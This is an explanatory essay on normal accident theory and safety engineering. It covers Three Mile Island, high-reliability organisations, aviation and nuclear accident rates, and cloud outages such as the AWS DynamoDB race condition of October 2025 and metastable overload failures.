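# Complexity and Unpredictable Failure in Advanced AI, and the Lessons of Safety Engineering

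## What does it mean to say that complex systems fail unpredictably?

Safety engineering aims to keep hazardous technology from doing harm. For much of its history, safety engineers looked for the component that had broken or the person who had erred, and responded with a better component, a backup or more training. In the early 1980s the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that this would never be enough for certain technologies, because their parts affect one another in so many ways that small faults will eventually combine into an accident that nobody had imagined and no single fault caused. He called this normal accident theory. It concerns socio-technical systems, meaning machines together with the people, rules and organisations that run them. Perrow developed the theory from the case of a nuclear power plant and later extended it to hospitals, financial markets and software.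 Whether it also fits advanced AI, and the companies that build and run it, depends a good deal on exactly what he claimed.

### Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped. A reactor of this type has two loops of water. The primary loop runs through the radioactive core and carries heat away. Water in the secondary loop absorbs that heat, turns to steam and drives a turbine. With the pumps stopped, the secondary loop no longer removed heat. The turbine shut down, pressure in the primary loop rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. After eight seconds, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. So far the plant had worked as its designers intended. But radioactive decay keeps heating a core after the chain reaction ends, at first with about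 6 percent of the earlier output, and water has to keep flowing to remove that heat.

Piccard's *Book Review* (2011) lists the four failures that Perrow identified behind the accident. First, perhaps a cupful of water leaked past a seal in the equipment that purifies the secondary water, and this probably produced the false signal that stopped the pumps. Second, the emergency pumps started correctly but were pushing against two closed valves. A maintenance crew had shut the valves two days earlier, and a repair tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown they were closed. Third, the relief valve should have closed again after thirteen seconds but stuck open. Fourth, a light on the control panel wrongly showed that the relief valve had closed.

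That light was itself a safety improvement. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) recounts that the utility installed it after the same valve had failed once before, but economised by using a light that showed only whether the valve had received an electrical signal to close, not its actual position. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) notes that three of the four failures had happened before, and that the staff would have easily handled any one of them if it had occurred alone.

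The combination of problems misled the staff. Water was escaping through the open valve, so the pressure fell until the water around the core began to boil. Steam takes up more room than water, so it pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, a tank that holds a cushion of steam and regulates the pressure. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the designers had seen no need for one, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators therefore judged by the level in the pressurizer, which was rising because the core was losing water.

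They had also learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without a cushion of steam in it, a pressure surge can break pipes. So when emergency pumps began to pour in about a thousand gallons a minute, the operators cut the flow back. One clue that they had it wrong was the hot drain pipe below the relief valve, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so they expected the pipe to be hot. About a hundred alarms had gone off within minutes, and at one point the computer's printed log was running an hour and a half behind events. Somebody finally shut a backup valve after two hours and twenty-two minutes, when a third of the coolant was already gone. Over half the core melted. The containment building held, and the NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray.

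Accounts of the accident disagreed about its cause. Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had built the reactor, blamed the operators, and a presidential commission mostly did too. Consultants to the NRC blamed the equipment, the way it presented information, and the training. The American Nuclear Society's *The TMI-2 Accident* likewise gives instrumentation and training as the "root causes". Perrow, who had written a paper for the commission, thought the whole dispute misguided. In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced nearly the same situation and had cut back the emergency water in the same way. The builder's own experts were still arguing over whether that was a mistake. An operator could know it was a mistake only by knowing which kind of accident was under way, and had to decide before anyone could know that. After 1979 the company issued the opposite instruction, but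 following it proved dangerous at another plant some months later, and the company moved back towards the old instruction. Perrow reasoned that if neither better people nor a better rule would reliably have helped, the trouble lay in how the plant's parts were connected.

This is a good argument, but someone had foreseen the accident. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at another utility, had described its dynamics in a report that reached the NRC in November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox the following April. Perrow answered that utilities were sending the NRC some 2,000 event reports a year, and that the one that mattered could be identified only in hindsight. That is fair, but it supports a more modest claim than his own, which was that such accidents are unforeseeable. The industry had the right sequence on file but had no way of telling that this one, out of thousands, was the one to worry about.

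### Complexity and coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999), the book that grew out of this work, Perrow identified two properties that make a system prone to such accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means that the parts can affect one another in ways that are unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden. Linear interactions, by contrast, follow the expected sequence or at least happen in plain view. If a crane's cable fails while a load hangs over a boiler, nobody planned it, but the crane operator can see exactly what comes next, so Perrow counted it as something people can guard against. He contrasted it with the case of the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The crew felt a slight jar, but the gash happened to lie where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat, ran past a shaft seal into the engine room,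 evaporated there and exploded.

Complexity in this sense has little to do with sophistication. Perrow classifies building fighter aircraft as linear, for example, even though it is difficult. Complexity is also a matter of degree, since linear interactions predominate in all systems. Piccard estimates that perhaps 99 percent of interactions are linear in a safe system, compared with 90 percent in a vulnerable one.

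The other property is tight coupling, which means the system has no slack, so a change in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. Processes cannot be delayed, steps must happen in a fixed order, and only one method works. Any spare or substitute must be designed in, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can improvise.

Perrow crossed the two properties to make a chart. One of his examples from each cell:

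| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam gives way, people understand what is happening but can't isolate the failure. A fault halfway along an assembly line does not interact in unexpected ways with one near the end, and workers can stop the line. Universities often produce surprises, but they can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision. Of these, only the nuclear plant combines surprises with no time to deal with them. Perrow put chemical plants, aircraft and space missions in the same category.

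A system accident, or normal accident, arises from several failures interacting in a way the designers did not anticipate. In a component failure accident, parts fail along a path the designers could anticipate, even if several fail in turn. System accidents can be normal without being frequent. Perrow compared them to dying, which is normal for us although we do it only once. Piccard reports Perrow's estimates that about a tenth of the roughly 3,000 event reports filed each year in the nuclear industry described accidents, and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year.

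Engineers build such systems for practical reasons. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another saves fuel, but a failure in the heat exchanger then disrupts both processes at once. Backups also add parts, and therefore interactions. Perrow thought that these systems place conflicting demands on the organisations that run them. Tight coupling calls for central control, because the response has to be immediate and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. But interactive complexity calls for discretion lower down, because only the people on the spot can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. He doubted that any organisation could do both. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents, are more hopeful.

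### Latent faults and the root cause

Perrow's theory singles out certain technologies, and *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) describes what such systems are like on an ordinary day. Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, wrote it as a list of eighteen short claims, with patient safety in mind. No journal formally published it, according to Psych Safety's entry on the text, but it circulated widely. A web engineer's post, *How Complex Systems Fail: A WebOps Perspective*, recommends it as required reading for people who run large websites.

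Cook began by observing that hazardous systems mostly work, because their owners have surrounded them with backups, procedures, training and rules that stop most faults before they matter. A catastrophe therefore needs several faults at once, each harmless by itself. It also follows that a complex system always runs partly broken, with many such faults present. Cook called these faults latent. They remain partly because removing them costs money and partly because, before an accident, it is hard to see what they could contribute to. The mixture keeps changing as people repair some faults and introduce others.

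Cook's best-known claim is that naming a "root cause" after an accident is "fundamentally wrong". A root cause usually means the single factor that explains a failure and whose removal would have prevented it. Perrow opens *Normal Accidents* with an example in which you miss a job interview because the coffee pot cracked, you locked your keys in the flat, the neighbour's car had a dead generator, and the bus drivers were on strike. If any one of these had not happened, you would have arrived on time, so all four qualify as root causes and none is the single cause. They are contributing factors, conditions that were jointly needed. People who call one of them the cause are choosing it on other grounds, such as which is cheapest to repair or whom they would like to blame. Cook attributed the practice to a social need for blame. That seems a little harsh, since choosing the factor most worth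 repairing is sensible, even though it doesn't show what caused the accident.

Even compiling the list takes judgement. Perrow's list for Three Mile Island includes the closed valves, but an operator found and opened them after eight minutes, and Perrow himself reported the view that they were not an important cause. If they mattered at all, it was because they confused people.

Cook offered almost no data, and some of his claims are too strong. He claimed that one fault is never enough to cause an accident, but that is true of a well-defended system more or less by definition. He also held that an identical accident is extraordinarily unlikely to recur, because the pattern of latent faults keeps changing, and that repairs aimed at the last accident therefore achieve little and usually add complexity. But Three Mile Island came close to repeating Davis-Besse eighteen months later, with the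 same type of valve, and a mundane, specific repair after Davis-Besse would have helped a great deal.

His remark that safety is emergent has held up better. An emergent property belongs to a whole system and not to any single part, as a traffic jam belongs to no one car. Nancy Leveson, an engineer whose hazard analysis methods start from this idea, told the trade magazine *Control* that accidents increasingly happen without any component failing, because the design as a whole is unsafe even though every part meets its specification. Testing the parts one at a time cannot reveal such a flaw.

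### Whether, which, and when

"Unpredictable" can mean that nobody can tell whether an accident will happen, that nobody can tell which accident it will be, or that nobody can tell when it will come and how much harm it will do. These meanings are easy to confuse, but a system can be unpredictable in one sense without being unpredictable in the others.

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident on any given day, independent of what happened on other days. The chance of getting through ten years without an accident is 0.9999 to the power of 3,650, or about 69 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 31 percent. With seventy such plants, the chance of at least one accident within a single year is about 92 percent. An insurer could use these figures to set a premium without knowing what would cause an accident.

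It is hard to predict which accident will occur because there are too many possible combinations of parts to check. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples that could interact. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each triple would need more than thirteen years of full-time work. Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island, and a hundred parts form 3.9 million sets of four. Operators there testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves alone, and a thousand valves form some 41 billion sets of four. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, because most parts never affect one another, and engineers are right to ignore them. But an interactively complex system has connections that no drawing shows, so engineers cannot tell from the drawings which combinations are safe to ignore. The nuclear industry of the 1970s dealt with this by training operators only on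 accidents that the designers had anticipated, usually ones with a single major cause.

The timing of an accident is also hard to predict. If a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each day, the average wait is about 27 years, but nearly 4 percent of such plants would have an accident in the first year and 16 percent would go fifty years without one. The size of an accident depends largely on luck. The explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England in 1974 killed 28 people, but it happened on a Saturday, when few workers were in and many of the townspeople were away shopping. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed at least 4,000 people in 1984, the American government counted seventeen releases in the United States over twenty years with the same catastrophic potential. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the other conditions for a disaster were missing each time.

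Perrow's word "inevitable" is a weaker claim than it seems. An accident with any fixed daily chance above zero becomes nearly certain over a long enough period, in a dam as much as in a reactor. Complex and tightly coupled systems are different because nobody can list their accidents beforehand and block them one by one.

Even predicting whether an accident will happen requires knowing the accident rate, and nobody knows that rate for a young technology. At the time of Three Mile Island the industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience, fewer than 35 of them with plants that large. Perrow projected from sixteen past accidents and near accidents that about sixteen more would happen within five years, but the category is so loose that it is hard to say whether he was right. In 1985 the NRC gave at least even odds of an accident worse than Three Mile Island before 2005, as the *Columbia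 Journal of Environmental Law*'s review of *Normal Accidents* (1985) noted. None happened in the United States, where Three Mile Island is still the worst accident at a commercial reactor. That shows little about the NRC's estimate, since an event with even odds often doesn't happen. But the regulator had also rebuilt operator training, instruments and inspection after 1979, and an accident rate is a poor basis for a twenty-year forecast when people are working to lower it.

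### What Perrow recommended

If better operators and more backups cannot eliminate system accidents, the remaining choice is how much of the technology to use. Perrow sorted technologies by their potential for catastrophe and the cost of doing without them. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because they had a very high potential for catastrophe and, in his view, affordable alternatives. He would restrict some marine transport and research on recombinant DNA, and would tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control and mining.

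This ranking depends heavily on Perrow's view of who gets hurt, as well as on normal accident theory. He gave most weight to bystanders and future generations, who never agreed to the risk, and less to operators and passengers. He described the weighing of costs as "impressionistic". Chemical plants are in the same cell of his chart as nuclear plants, but he put them in a different class of policy.

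He also conceded that the worst disasters of the following years did not fit the theory. He wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that Bhopal, the explosion at Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were all avoidable and resulted from large mistakes by designers, managers and workers. Ordinary negligence alone can therefore make a technology too dangerous to keep. By then he offered a wider choice of remedies. Owners could scale dangerous systems down, make them more linear and more loosely coupled, move them away from cities, or pay the full cost of their accidents. He thought engineers might in time make nuclear plants highly reliable. The year 2000 date change also reassured him, because many computers failed but the failures did not spread.

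The meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan revived the view that some complex systems with catastrophic potential are "just too dangerous to exist", as Perrow (2011) put it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wrote that governments and companies could always do more, but that no amount of human effort would make these systems safe.

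## Do nuclear power, aviation and chemical plants bear the claim out?

Perrow held that no amount of effort would make certain technologies safe. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to have made such technologies safe. They agreed with Perrow that hazardous, tightly coupled operations usually fail badly at some point, but they knew of a few that hardly ever did, including air traffic control, the electricity grid run by Pacific Gas & Electric, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers.

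### On the flight deck

An aircraft carrier lands jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and live bombs. The crew is mostly young, and nearly all of it is replaced about every forty months. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, noted that the manuals covered individual tasks but rarely how to combine them, and that probably nobody in the navy knew every task involved.

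Each incoming aircraft hooks a cable, and machinery below deck brakes it. Sailors must set four separate braking engines for the aircraft's weight and speed. Too heavy a setting can pull out the hook, and too light a setting lets the aircraft roll off the deck into the sea. Up to a dozen people listen as the crews call out and repeat the settings. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had made 250,000 such landings, which took about a million settings, with no recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Veterans estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in twenty years, but nobody counted the errors that someone had caught in time.

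The crews also had a way around Perrow's dilemma, in which tight coupling requires central control but complexity requires discretion on the spot. Although a carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking anyone. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong. The high turnover also helped, because it forced the ship to train people constantly and made complacency less likely.

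In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed this kind of research into five traits of high-reliability organisations. Members are preoccupied with failure, so they treat small errors as signs of larger trouble. They are reluctant to simplify, stay sensitive to day-to-day operations, and are committed to resilience, which means practising how to recover from surprises. They also defer to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank.

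It is hard to know how much these traits explain, because the researchers chose organisations that already had good records and so could not tell whether others had the same traits and failed anyway. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that the chosen cases were unusually favourable. The carriers were operating in peacetime and could cancel flights in bad weather. The sailor on deck could only stop a landing, and stopping one is nearly always safe over an empty sea. At a busy airport, though, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly towards an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and can't judge that risk from the cockpit.

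Air traffic control is an even weaker counterexample to Perrow, because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors with limited handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart to give controllers time to correct mistakes. Its record is good evidence that slack improves safety, but it doesn't show that a good safety culture makes slack unnecessary.

High reliability also seems to be local and fragile. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original researchers had studied small parts of much larger organisations. Despite its successful landings, the *Enterprise* ran onto a rock off San diego, and Rochlin and colleagues suspected that a demanding exercise, which combined two that were usually separate, contributed to the accident. In 2001 the submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese fishing vessel and killed nine people. The sonar operator and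 another technician had not questioned their captain's actions, although their jobs required them to. According to APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, the submarine had lost its culture of reliability within hours.

### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The American nuclear forces had stronger reasons than almost anyone to be reliable. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared their Cold War near misses with what each school would lead one to expect, and concluded that the evidence favored Perrow. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) describes a false alarm in 1979 that led the United States to begin preparing to retaliate against a major Soviet attack that did not exist. Data from a training tape had entered the warning computers just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed.

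Leveson and colleagues thought that Sagan's collection of near misses could support either side, since it might show how lucky the world has been or how many layers of defence stood between a mishap and a war. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because even a 1 percent chance each year would leave a 45 percent chance of eighty years without a detonation. The near misses are more informative because there are many more of them, and they show that strange combinations of faults occur even in an organisation that tries very hard to prevent them.

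### Putting numbers on it

Testing whether complexity and coupling raise the accident rate requires comparing many similar plants, which case studies like these can't do. Seventeen years after Perrow's book, very few people had tried, according to Frederick Wolf's *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). His follow-up, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), compared the number of accidental releases of hazardous substances at 70 American oil refineries from 1993 to 1997 with the resources available to each refinery. Wolf treated resources as a factor in coupling, since a plant with little to spare has little slack. The two were related, with a p-value of .01, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a relationship about one time in a hundred. Wolf concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budgets as well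 as from the manufacturing process.

That finding is useful, but "validated" is too strong. A refinery can release chemicals because several faults interacted or because a single worn seal leaked, and the count does not distinguish between the two. A refinery that is short of money may also skimp on maintenance, so its parts break more often, which can be explained without Perrow's theory.

Leveson and colleagues made a rougher comparison across whole industries. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous corner of his chart, yet both have low accident rates, while mining sits lower on the chart and has a terrible accident history. They also mistakenly cited refineries and chemical plants as dangerous industries that he had rated as safe, when he had put chemical plants in the same corner as reactors. Mining is also an imperfect counterexample, because Perrow was predicting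 system accidents, which involve hidden interactions, and a mine roof can fall on people without them.

Their better objection is that Perrow classified whole industries when he should have classified designs. Two reactors can differ greatly in complexity and coupling, and spacecraft engineers favour loosely coupled designs, although Perrow put space missions among the complex, tightly coupled systems. He admitted in a footnote that he may have judged a system's complexity and coupling partly by how often it had system accidents, in which case his classification can't also explain those accidents.

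The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers only a tiny category of accidents, that its terms are too vague to settle which ones, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. Disagreement over particular accidents supports the charge of vagueness. Rochlin and colleagues wrote in 1987 that Bhopal and Chernobyl met Perrow's criteria, but Perrow later said that both were avoidable and did not fit. Hopkins also wrote about the 1998 explosion at Longford, an Exxon gas plant in Australia, where the company had made an ordinary lapse. Understanding Society's *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) reports that it had carried out the standard exercise of imagining everything that might go wrong for some of the plant's risks, but not for all of them.

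John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, defended Perrow in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010). He replied that few critics deny that system accidents exist, and that the theory is valuable because it forces people to accept that some accidents are unpreventable. He is right on both points, but he concedes most of what Hopkins wanted. If system accidents are rare, their existence is weak evidence of how dangerous a technology is overall.

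### Sound parts and known faults

Leveson and colleagues also accuse both schools of confusing reliability with safety. A reliable part does what its specification requires, whereas a safe system avoids unacceptable losses. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, which produced brief false signals that engineers had expected. As its specification required, the software treated these as a landing and shut down the engines. The lander fell and was lost, although every part had worked correctly. A backup copy of the software would have done the same thing. Perrow defined accidents as beginning with a failure, which excludes this one even though an unforeseen interaction caused it.

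The same confusion can affect how companies measure safety. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. Bill Hoyle, a former manager of investigations at the US Chemical Safety Board, said in Safety+Health's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’* that the site had a very low injury rate while its process safety was "in shambles". The injury rate counted incidents such as sprains and falls, so it gave managers almost no information about the risk of an explosion.

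Ding, a political scientist, thinks both schools start too late because they concentrate on how armed forces operate a system after receiving it. He traced several military accidents to software faults that people already knew about. In 1991 an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot air defence system failed to intercept it. The system had a timing error that grew the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a patch, but had not made it a priority because they doubted anyone would run the system for so long without restarting it. In 2003 Patriots shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq. Exercises had already shown that the system had trouble telling friend from foe. In 2017 ten sailors died when the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker. Crews had already been regularly disabling the destroyer's touch-screen controls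 to avoid steering by accident.

These cases count heavily against the idea that accidents in complex software must be unforeseeable, but they don't disprove it. Ding accepts that one of the 2003 shootdowns fits Perrow's theory quite well, because Patriot radars working close together had produced false missile tracks. A known fault is a useful warning only if somebody can pick it out from the other known faults, which was also the difficulty before Three Mile Island.

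### When the theory behind a part is wrong

Downer describes a kind of accident that neither Perrow nor his critics had allowed for. On 28 April 1988, an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant had been swept out through the hole. To prevent such a failure, Boeing had used straps to divide the skin into ten-inch panels, so that a tear would open a single flap and release the pressure gently. The design could tolerate cracks up to 40 inches long, and engineers believed that no fatigue crack could grow from invisible to that length between two inspections.

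Boeing had also tested the fuselage by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and by pressurising and depressurising half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its intended life. But the test fuselage was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was nineteen years old, had badly bonded joints, and flew in warm, salty air. Salt water got between the metal sheets, tiny cracks formed at neighbouring rivets, and the cracks suddenly joined into one that ran past the straps meant to stop it.

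Downer uses the term "epistemic accident" for one that happens because a technical belief turns out to be wrong even though engineers had good reason to hold it. Such an accident can happen without complexity or tight coupling. It is more likely in novel designs, and it will probably happen again until someone understands the cause. In 1954 two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months because their square windows concentrated stress at the corners. After the second loss, investigators recovered the wreckage and found the cause, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Downer argues that engineers learn much less from a system accident, because the same combination of small faults is unlikely to recur.

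John Downer calls epistemic accidents unavoidable, but that is debatable for Aloha Airlines Flight 243. The industry already knew that some early 737s had poor bonding and cracked skins, and the official investigators criticised the airline's maintenance. A more suspicious engineer might have tested a badly glued fuselage. But engineers can't test every combination of age, climate and manufacturing flaw, so they will hold some wrong beliefs until an aircraft exposes them.

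### Why flying became safe

In 2025 airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, according to IATA (2026), their trade association. Eight of these were fatal and killed 394 people on board, compared with seven and 244 the year before. Fatal accidents average about six a year, and chance alone would produce eight or more roughly one year in four, so the increase is weak evidence that flying became more dangerous. But over the longer term the rate has fallen, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. At the later rate, someone who flew once a day would go about 15,000 years, on average, before being on a flight with a fatal accident.

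This is awkward for Perrow, who classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled. The slack that air traffic control provides explains part of it, but not why the aircraft themselves so rarely fail. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) finds the record puzzling even without Perrow's theory. American regulators require each safety-critical system to run for an average of a billion hours between failures. Demonstrating that directly would mean running one for over 114,000 years, so engineers test parts to a lower standard and multiply their chances of failure. If two independent parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But parts are never perfectly independent. A flock of birds that hits one engine, for example, may well hit the other. Calculations like these shouldn't be accurate to one in a billion, yet airliners have been about as reliable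 as predicted.

Downer's explanation is that the industry doesn't really rely on the calculations. Manufacturers have been refining the same basic airliner for almost seventy years, and they adopted computerised flight controls and composite materials only after air forces had used them for decades. A new model is therefore so similar to older ones that regulators can largely infer its reliability from theirs. Thousands of aircraft flying nearly all day also expose rare faults that no laboratory would find. Because the designs change so little, lessons from one crash still apply to the next generation. Airlines have a strong commercial reason to cooperate, since passengers avoid models that have crashed.

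Air accident investigators will spend years searching an ocean floor for a wreck, and the whole industry can use what they find. IATA worries that late investigation reports are now holding back further improvement, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. Airlines can learn the same lessons from near misses, without the deaths, but only if those lessons are shared across the industry. In 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential scheme through which pilots of any airline can report such events.

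None of this protects an airline from carelessness. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer blamed a simple manufacturing or maintenance error, which he found ominous because such errors had become so rare in aviation.

Slow change has drawbacks too. Leveson and colleagues observed in 2009 that air traffic control had stayed largely unchanged for thirty years, mainly because nobody could introduce new technology safely, and that congestion was growing as a result. Manufacturers did take a leap with Concorde, which needed new wings, new alloys and an unprecedented cruising altitude. It flew for 24 years without a fatal accident before one crashed near Paris in 2000. Its reputation for safety rested on little evidence, because the fleet made only about 50,000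 flights in all. An aircraft that crashed once in 50,000 flights, on average, would have had a better than one in three chance of completing that many safely.

Nuclear power is closer to Concorde than to the 737 because reactors are few and varied. The world had only about 400 working reactors in 2011, of several types, and builders adapt even nominally identical ones to each site. Downer cites an estimate of one serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, which for 400 reactors would mean one every seven or eight years. The estimate is rough, because it depends on whether Fukushima counts as one meltdown or three, and it covers old plants as well as new. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts argued that those reactors were too different from others for the accidents to be evidence about the others' safety. Downer points out that, by the same reasoning, accident-free years at some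 reactors are not evidence that others are safe.

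## How do large software services fail?

Aviation became safe partly because its designs change slowly. Cloud computing, in which a few companies rent computing power and software to everyone else, changes much faster, and engineers keep modifying its services while millions of people are using them. Most AI deployments run on this infrastructure, and people compare them with cloud services more often than with aircraft or reactors.

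### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the largest cloud companies, runs a database called DynamoDB that serves outside customers and many of AWS's own products. Before a program can connect to DynamoDB, it has to look up a numerical address in DNS, the internet's directory of names. These addresses change constantly as AWS adds and replaces equipment, so software keeps the directory up to date. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to use, and another called the Enactor copies the plan into the directory. For safety, AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in separate locations.

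Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, one copy of the Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force. But while it worked through its list, the Planner issued many newer plans, and a faster copy applied the latest of them. The slow copy then reached DynamoDB's main address for northern Virginia and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Meanwhile, the faster copy had begun deleting very old plans, and it deleted the one that the slow copy had just put in force. This emptied the directory entry at 11:48 p.m. and left the records in a state that none of the three copies could repair.

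Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process finishes first. AWS engineers found the empty entry within fifty minutes and restored it by 2:25 a.m., but by then the trouble had spread to EC2, the AWS product that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical machine and checks on the machine every few minutes. Those checks depend on DynamoDB, so they failed during the outage and the leases gradually ran out. Customers whose virtual servers were already running noticed nothing, but EC2 cannot start a new virtual server on a machine without a lease.

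When DynamoDB came back, the management software tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that they expired again before the software could finish, and each expired lease added more work to the queue. AWS had no procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began restricting new work and restarting the management software, which emptied the queues. An hour and a quarter later, all the leases were back.

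The delay had created a backlog of network settings, so new servers started without working connections. Automatic health checks then failed for healthy equipment and took it out of service, then put it back when the next check passed. Engineers eventually switched off part of this automation. People phoning companies that used Amazon's call-centre product got busy tones or silence, and heise online's *AWS Outage* reported that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. Some customers on other continents could not log in to their data warehouses, because a defect made the software look up user groups in Virginia. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but then blocked customers from opening support cases because a subsystem returned wrong information, and the site's designers had prepared only for it not responding.

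AWS says the outage ended at 2:20 p.m. The directory entry had been wrong for a little over two and a half hours, and recovery took nearly twelve more. The race condition, which AWS calls the root cause, explains why DynamoDB went down but not why everything else took so long to recover.

In Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about incidents, lists five mechanisms that interacted in the outage: the three copies, a lock to keep them from working at once, the clean-up, a rule that each update must succeed completely or not at all, and a way to return quickly to an earlier plan. All five were meant to make the service more reliable. This is close to what Perrow described, although nothing had broken when the trouble began, and the slow copy was still working.

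The outage may have been foreseeable, since programming courses warn against checking a condition once and acting on it much later. Afterward, AWS engineers built a formal model, a mathematical description that lets a computer search through the possible orders of events. They found that incremental changes to the original design had introduced the race condition. A formal check at the design stage would therefore not have found the fault, but repeating the check after each change might have. That would have taken a lot of work, though AWS also used an AI tool to compare the model with the code, which could reduce that work.

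The response had some of the same problems as the one at Three Mile Island. So many alerts went off that engineers needed fifteen minutes to find the one that mattered. In a talk transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team said the team had labelled its records with long random identifiers because it expected only machines to read them. Tired engineers then had to tell the identifiers apart in the middle of the night.

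### Failures that outlast their trigger

EC2's trouble with its leases was a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has ended. The term comes from *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021).

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. If a user's software gets no answer within two seconds, it sends the request once more. A fault then halves the capacity to 500 for one minute. Requests now arrive faster than the service can answer them, and within about four seconds the queue is so long that nobody gets an answer in time. Soon every request is going out twice, which raises the load to 1,600 a second. By the time engineers repair the fault, about 60,000 requests are waiting.

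Capacity is now back to 1,000 requests per second, enough for the 800 that users want to make. But each new request waits about a minute in the queue, so the user's software gives up and sends it again. The servers spend all their time on answers that nobody is waiting for any more. The repeated requests keep the load at 1,600, so the queue grows by 600 every second and the service stays down although the fault is gone.

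To end this, operators have to turn users away. If they admit only 400 new requests a second, retries bring the load to 800, and the queue shrinks by 200 a second. A queue of 60,000 requests would then clear in five minutes. Every ten minutes they delay adds 360,000 requests to the queue and half an hour to the recovery.

If the normal load were below 500, doubling it would not exceed the capacity, and the service would recover by itself. Bronson and colleagues call such a service stable. A service with a normal load between 500 and 1,000 is vulnerable, although it may run well for years. In this example, the owner would need 60 percent more capacity to be safe and would hardly ever use it. It would be cheaper to limit retries to a tenth of the original requests, so that the load could never exceed 880. But somebody has to think of this limit before a failure happens, and retries are helpful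 on an ordinary day.

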